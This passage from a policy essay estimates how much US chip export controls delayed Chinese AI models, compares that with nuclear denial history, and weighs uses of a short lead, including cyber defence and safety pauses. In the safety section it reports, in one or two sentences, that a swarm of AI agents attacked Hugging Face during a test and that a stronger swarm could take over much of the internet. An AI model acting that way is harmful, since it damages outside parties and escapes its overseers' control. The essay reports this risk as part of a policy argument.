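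The best estimate therefore seems to be that the controls, as enforced, had caused a delay of two to five months by 2026, roughly a quarter to three fifths of the lag. This figure depends heavily on a tentative price estimate, one spending ratio, and the assumption that the controls did not change the leaders' own pace. Spending on AI chips is probably a better guide than Rhodium's tenfold gap in data-centre investment, which includes ordinary cloud computing. If the tenfold gap were the right measure, the formula would predict a lag of eight to ten months from money alone, leaving nothing for the controls to explain.

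### A lag older than the strict rules

The measured lag was longest when the controls were loosest. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until October 2023, and they bought heavily, yet seven months later their best models were still more than a year behind. Most of that early lag must have come from a late start, since few Chinese companies bought AI chips in 2020 or 2021, when American developers were scaling up.

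China's lag halved after the controls tightened, probably because Chinese developers were catching up quickly for other reasons rather than because the controls helped them. The controls may have stopped them from catching up completely. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but on Epoch AI's index they ended the year about eight months behind. The gap stopped closing at about the time that chips bought in 2023 were probably becoming inadequate for the largest training runs. That timing fits the case for the controls, but it also fits the view that copying is quick until the copier has nearly caught up.

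Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* concludes that, "prima facie", the controls have not created a significant gap at the frontier. That is a fair reading of the lag, but how much the controls delayed China depends on where it would have been without them.

### Distillation, leaks and American pauses

Other causes distort the measured lag in different directions, and distillation shortens it. Anthropic says it linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's design. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims. Chan, who has no such interest, thinks distillation is a serious problem but does not fully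 explain the Chinese models' progress, and points to original research that American scientists recognise.

If distillation shortened the lag by several months, a shortage of chips could be setting Chinese developers back by more than the lag itself. In that case, the lag could grow when American companies get better at blocking distillation, even if China's chip supply stays the same.

Smuggled and rented chips also shorten the lag. They supply about half of ChinaTalk's total, so the record since 2022 shows the effect of partly enforced rules. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI's researchers doubted that smuggling would supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap in compute with the largest American cloud companies.

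American companies have also slowed themselves down. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks on safety grounds, and it paused more work in September. A pause by the leader shortens the lag by at most the length of the pause, so a few weeks can have had little effect on a lag of six to nine months. The gap on the broad indexes also grew that autumn.

### What Chinese executives say

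Chinese AI companies know more than anyone about how much the controls hurt them, but their executives speak to investors, officials and customers, who may each want to hear something different.

In January 2026 several leaders of Chinese AI played down the idea of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his company's compute, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now better known as Z.ai), said the gap might be widening. Both men stood to gain from more money and chips, but Lin's account fits the growth in demand. Daily use of Chinese models rose more than a thousandfold between the start of 2024 and March 2026, according to a Chinese official whom BOFIT cites.

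Five months later Tang sounded different. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang answered that it "won't take that long", according to the Hindustan Times. By then Z.ai had released a strong model and needed investors to believe in the next one. Neither remark deserves much weight.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has also changed his account, though for understandable reasons. In November 2023, a month after Washington banned the H800, he said the company had "enough chips" to develop its Hunyuan model (South China Morning Post's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*). Tencent had been first to order the H800 and could draw on its stock for a while. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, he said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably slow the training of Tencent's next model (CNA's *Chinese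 tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Bad news from an executive is more credible than good news because it can lower the share price, but it also gives Lau an excuse if the next model disappoints.

On the same call, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the rule would not substantially hurt cloud revenue, because that business mostly runs finished models. He said domestic chips could now do this in "surprisingly limited" numbers. If he is right, the rule limits how soon Tencent can train a model more than how many customers it can serve. That would count against the argument that denial works mainly by limiting how many copies of a model a country can run. However, Mitchell was reassuring investors on a day when Tencent's revenue had missed forecasts.

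Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that 2027 and 2028 might be the tightest years for compute in China, and said Alibaba might lower its target of 20 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. He also said that domestic compute was developing "faster than we expected" and that Alibaba's own chips would fully support very large training runs by early 2027, according to Yicai Global. Because Alibaba sells those chips, his warning about shortages deserves more weight than his prediction about what the chips will do.

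The most specific evidence comes from anonymous sources, who told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and had missed the date, according to The Business Times. One source blamed better safeguards against distillation for part of the delay, and said the new computing restrictions could push the release into 2027. Those restrictions took effect only on 19 November and gave existing rental services 90 days to obtain licences, so they can hardly have caused a delay that had already happened.

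Moonshot's case is closer to a direct measurement of delay. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so its next major model would be due around January 2027. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027, and that losing all overseas compute could stretch the usual six months between major releases to a year or more. That implies a delay of about six months. This is one person's estimate, but it compares the company's new schedule with its old one, and a lag does not show that difference. Moonshot is unusually exposed to losing overseas compute because it rents its chips and prefers foreign providers.

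### What the record says about strict enforcement

Nobody has yet tested strict controls. From October 2022 to November 2026, Chinese companies could always get advanced chips somewhere.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the leaks shortened China's lag. Without smuggled and rented chips, China would have had about 1.37 million H100e instead of 2.8 million, and its lag would have been about three months longer. If Washington had also blocked the H20 from the start, and TSMC had caught Huawei's front companies before making their dies, China might have had as little as 440,000 H100e. By the formula, its lag would then have been seven to eight months longer than it was, or about double.

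That last figure is an upper limit, because Chinese companies denied one source of chips would have spent more on others, and Chinese factories would have made some of the chips that TSMC made. But the calculation assumes that Chinese compute would have kept growing at the leader's pace from a lower base. If strict controls had stopped that growth, the lag would have lengthened every year.

This is why the lag since 2022 cannot settle the argument between supporters and critics. The six or nine months that critics point to show that leaky controls did not hold China far back, but supporters' expectation that strict controls would do much better rests on a calculation that no real case has tested yet.

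### The November rule as a test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of November 2026 should provide a better test, because it targets the largest single source of China's compute. Some existing operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Models released in the first half of 2027 will therefore have done much of their training on chips rented before the deadline, so late 2027 is about the earliest that the rule's effect can be judged fairly.

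Ending every rental would leave China with 1.82 million H100e, which raises the compute gap by a factor of about 1.56 and adds roughly two months to the steady lag. After that, the change in the lag each year depends on how fast China's remaining compute grows:

yearly change in lag = 1 − ln(g × f) / ln G, in years

Here g is the yearly gain from better methods and f is the yearly growth in China's compute. If f equals the leader's own growth in compute, taken as fivefold, the lag stays the same. Starting from seven months, the results after a year are:

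| What happens to China's compute | Lag in late 2027 |
|---|---|
| Rentals continue, and compute grows as fast as the leader's | 7 months |
| Rentals end, and the rest grows as fast as the leader's | 9 months |
| Rentals end, and the rest doubles | 12 to 13 months |
| Rentals end, and the rest stays flat | 14 to 16 months |

The third row is the most useful prediction if the rule is enforced, though doubling may be optimistic. Huawei's expected 2026 output of 880,000 H100e would raise the stock inside China by about half, and is less than the compute Chinese companies were renting. The rest of the doubling would have to come from other Chinese chipmakers, smuggling and lawful purchases of weaker chips.

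If compute matters as much as the formula implies, Chinese models should trail by about a year in late 2027. A lag below nine months would count against the formula, provided the rentals had really ended. A lag between nine months and a year would be hard to interpret, because the lag was already growing before the rule. Companies can also reduce the effect for a time by moving chips from other work to training, and the largest ones have stockpiles.

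Differences between companies may show more than the average about whether chip controls explain the gap. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other developers, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls*, in The Straits Times, reports that analysts at the Japanese bank Nomura think independent laboratories, perhaps excepting DeepSeek, will struggle more than Alibaba and ByteDance. It also reports that JPMorgan's analysts expect the rule to hurt Alibaba less than smaller companies such as MiniMax. If compute is the cause, Moonshot and MiniMax should slip furthest and DeepSeek least. If they all slip about equally, a common cause such as blocked distillation or faster American progress is more likely.

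Chan suggests a way to separate the effect of restricting chips from the effect of blocking distillation. Blocking distillation mostly affects the later stages of training, which produce the smaller updates between major releases. Losing remote compute mostly affects the large pre-training runs that new flagship models need. If Chinese companies keep releasing updates on time but their new flagships come late, a lack of chips is probably the cause.

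The rule's effect will be harder to separate from that of the other measures taken in the same month. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, and on 30 November it said it had deployed technology to track its chips' location, according to the Hindustan Times. The *Financial Times* reported that it had also told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. A longer lag in late 2027 would therefore be evidence about the effect of tighter denial in general, rather than the rule alone.

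The test also requires measuring how the rule affects China's compute. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia and stepped up its search for compute in Europe. If Chinese companies find as many chips elsewhere, a short lag in late 2027 would show only that the rule failed to deny them compute, and strict denial would still be untested. But if the rentals end and a Qwen model that Alibaba trains on its own chips trails the frontier by only six months, supporters of the controls would have to explain why losing so much compute made so little difference.

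## What a delay of months or years can be used for

Denial probably delayed a state determined to build a bomb by one to five years, and the chip controls had probably delayed Chinese AI by two to five months by 2026. Nuclear delay was most useful when a country's politics changed before its bomb was ready. Few governments change in five months, so a delay in AI has to be used for something that takes less time.

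### When politics changed first

South Korea's military ruler, Park Chung-hee, authorised work on nuclear weapons technology in late 1974, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. The Wilson Center's *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* cites a secret report that he had told his scientists to build bombs by 1977. Park wanted to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, the two White House aides proposed warning Seoul that it could lose a pending American loan for a power reactor if it bought the plant. France and Canada also helped stop the purchase, according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

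Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the programme that December. His intelligence chief shot him dead in 1979, and South Korea became a democracy in 1987. The 1977 target was probably unrealistic, but a delay of two years past that date was enough to outlast Park.

Taiwan took longer. It promised in September 1976 not to build reprocessing plants, but a year later international inspectors caught it trying to use spent fuel outside its research reactor, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo’s Nuclear Ambitions* (2016). *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes how Taiwan left Washington unsure whether it had stopped, even though it was a dependent ally.

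In January 1988 the CIA smuggled its informant Chang Hsien-yi, a nuclear scientist, out of Taiwan. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and the Reagan administration used the moment to press his reformist successor, Lee Teng-hui, according to ABC 17 News. By March Taiwan had stopped building a secret plutonium plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Taiwan was then perhaps a year or two from a deliverable weapon, so a slightly shorter delay might have been useless.

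Argentina and Brazil developed uranium enrichment in secret under military governments, despite supplier restrictions. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Their new presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint inspection agency and agreed to international inspection. Neither government had clearly decided to build a bomb, so it is hard to say how much the restrictions contributed to this outcome.

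Delay didn't help when politics stayed the same or changed in the wrong direction. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started Pakistan's programme, and the general who overthrew him in 1977 continued it. Washington cut off aid over the enrichment work in 1979, then restored it in 1981 because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. North Korea froze its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement, but the same family was still in power when the agreement collapsed eight years later, and the country tested a nuclear device in 2006.

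A simple formula shows why length matters so much here. If the chance of a political change that ends the programme is p each year, the chance that it happens during a delay of T years is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^T

| Length of delay | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2% | 4% |
| 1 year | 5% | 10% |
| 5 years | 23% | 41% |
| 12 years | 46% | 72% |

The values of p are invented, but for any plausible value a delay of five months gives politics very little time to change.

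### What seven months of AI progress amounts to

Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year, so a seven-month lag equals about 8 points (14 × 7/12). That is a noticeable gap, close to the 8.7 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and roughly what separated GPT-5.5 from DeepSeek V4 Pro in the US government's tests.

The two- to five-month delay due to the controls corresponds to 2 to 6 points. These conversions depend on how fast the leaders are improving. Models without the newer reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace seven months would correspond to 3.5 points. A seven-month lead now corresponds to more than twice that.

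### A head start for defenders

Cyber security is the clearest example of how to use a delay of a few months. Suppose a company builds a model that is much better than earlier ones at finding software flaws, and lets only selected defenders use it. The defenders can search their own programs for flaws, write and test fixes, and get customers to install them. They need to finish before a similar model appears with open weights, because attackers can download that model and remove its safeguards.

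A limited group got access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Defenders would have four to seven months going by the UK AI Security Institute's cyber lag, or 11 months going by the forecast based on general capability.

The table below uses invented repair speeds to show how much of the work each window would allow.

| Time needed to fix half the flaws | Flaws left after 4 months | After 7 months | After 11 months |
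|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 28% |
| 2 years | 89% | 82% | 73% |

A cloud company that updates its own servers might be in the top row. A factory with old control equipment is probably in the bottom row, and seven months would help it little. If chip controls account for three of the seven months, they reduce the share of flaws left in the middle row from 63 to 45 per cent. That seems a real benefit, though temporary, because the next model will find flaws this one missed.

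Publishing fixes during this window also puts anyone who is slow to install them at greater risk, because attackers can study a fix to work out what was wrong. The head start exists only if the developer restricts access to the model. If it sells the model to everyone at once, attackers need only get past its safeguards.

Nuclear delay offered no equivalent. A neighbour could not have made itself safe from a new bomb by working hard for seven months.

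### Does a short lead grow?

The hope that a short lead will last, which Amodei shares, depends on AI helping to build its successors. To see how that might work, suppose that two companies follow the same path seven months apart, and that research speeds up once a company's models reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and pulls away for seven months. Then the follower reaches it and speeds up too. The lag is still seven months, but it covers more progress:

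| Pace of progress | Points a year | Gap after a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Today's trend | 14 | 8 points |
| Twice as fast | 28 | 16 points |
| Four times as fast | 56 | 33 points |

Sixteen points is about the gain from GPT-5 to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which took 14 months. The lag itself would also grow if the follower could not speed up as much as the leader. That is plausible for a country short of chips, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas.

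Whether research is speeding up in this way is uncertain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and eight colleagues work out how strong the feedback would have to be. Progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips if

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when existing methods get 1 per cent better. It is low if good ideas are becoming harder to find. b is the percentage change in that rate when models become 1 per cent more capable, and c is how much more capable models become when methods improve by 1 per cent.

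The condition is met only if each extra point on Epoch AI's index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and his colleagues estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much the tools help. They call this estimate back-of-the-envelope and think the gain has been rising.

A company below the threshold can still benefit a lot from its lead. At 9 per cent a point, an eight-point lead roughly doubles research productivity (1.09^8 ≈ 2). The leader's progress would speed up by less, because new ideas get harder to find and experiments still need compute. Cunningham and his colleagues warn that models might improve quickly at AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. In that case even a growing lead might bring a country little economic or military advantage.

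Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. That month its chief executive wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. Both statements can be true if the speed-up was less than twofold, or too recent to count as sustained.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason not to rely too much on the absence of visible acceleration. It applies the reproduction number, used to study epidemics, to AI development. If one improvement to an AI system leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next system, gains compound, and if it leads to less than one, they fade. The number can pass one before anybody notices. With a reproduction number of 0.9, an improvement of size 1 shrinks to 0.81 after two rounds of development, and with 1.1 it grows to 1.21. These would be difficult to tell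 apart in noisy test scores, but after ten rounds the figures are 0.35 and 2.6.

Progress may have sped up more recently. Fable 5.2's record score in November was 11.5 points above Claude Fable 5's score five months earlier, a gain at nearly twice the usual rate. One strong release is weak evidence, and Epoch AI revises its scores, but most of the evidence against compounding predates this jump.

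### Uses for which an older model will do

If AI's value grows gradually, as Horowitz and Kahn argue in their AI Frontiers essay, a short lead should matter less than it does with nuclear weapons. They accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal lead in one model would become military domination when factories, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. He says Amodei asserts this link more than he demonstrates it.

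A short delay probably matters little for most uses. If a tax office needs a model that scores 155, a country seven months behind loses seven months of benefit and then has what it needs. In a contest, the loss continues for as long as the gap does. If an attacker's model is always eight points better than the defender's, the defender stays at a disadvantage even as its own model improves. So a short lead is worth most in cyber attacks, intelligence and perhaps AI research itself, and much less in the ordinary economy.

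### Spending the lead on safety

A country that is ahead can also use its lead to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of stronger ones. He now thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend.

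One of Amodei's reasons is an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. He worries that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Denying chips to China helps prevent accidents in American laboratories only indirectly, by letting American companies slow down with less fear that China will overtake them.

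A year or two is longer than the current American lead. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones could keep learning from the models already on sale and would probably catch up in about seven months. Slowing down would shrink the lead less, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which estimates that Chinese models would trail by 13 to 14 months, about twice as far as now, if they could not follow American ones. If American companies delayed each new model by an extra six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less material to copy, so the gap might hardly change.

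The article also argues that American companies could give up much of their compute and lose relatively little of their lead. The formula used earlier supports this. If the leader gave up half its compute, its lead would shrink by ln 2 / ln G years, or two to three months when G is between 15 and 30.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a more specific proposal. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, models the effect for the AI Futures Project:

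| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

These figures are medians from very wide ranges. They are similar to the two to five months by which the chip controls have delayed China, so the controls may have provided roughly enough time for the longer waiting period. Lifland welcomes the idea but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research and negotiate a slowdown with China.

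A lead only helps safety if whoever has it uses it for safety. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the figure is slightly too low.

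Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's strategy spurs its rivals to race as well, and that its safety standards are too low to justify this.

The American government may not want to use the lead for safety. President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A government that sees AI this way is more likely to use extra months to get further ahead.
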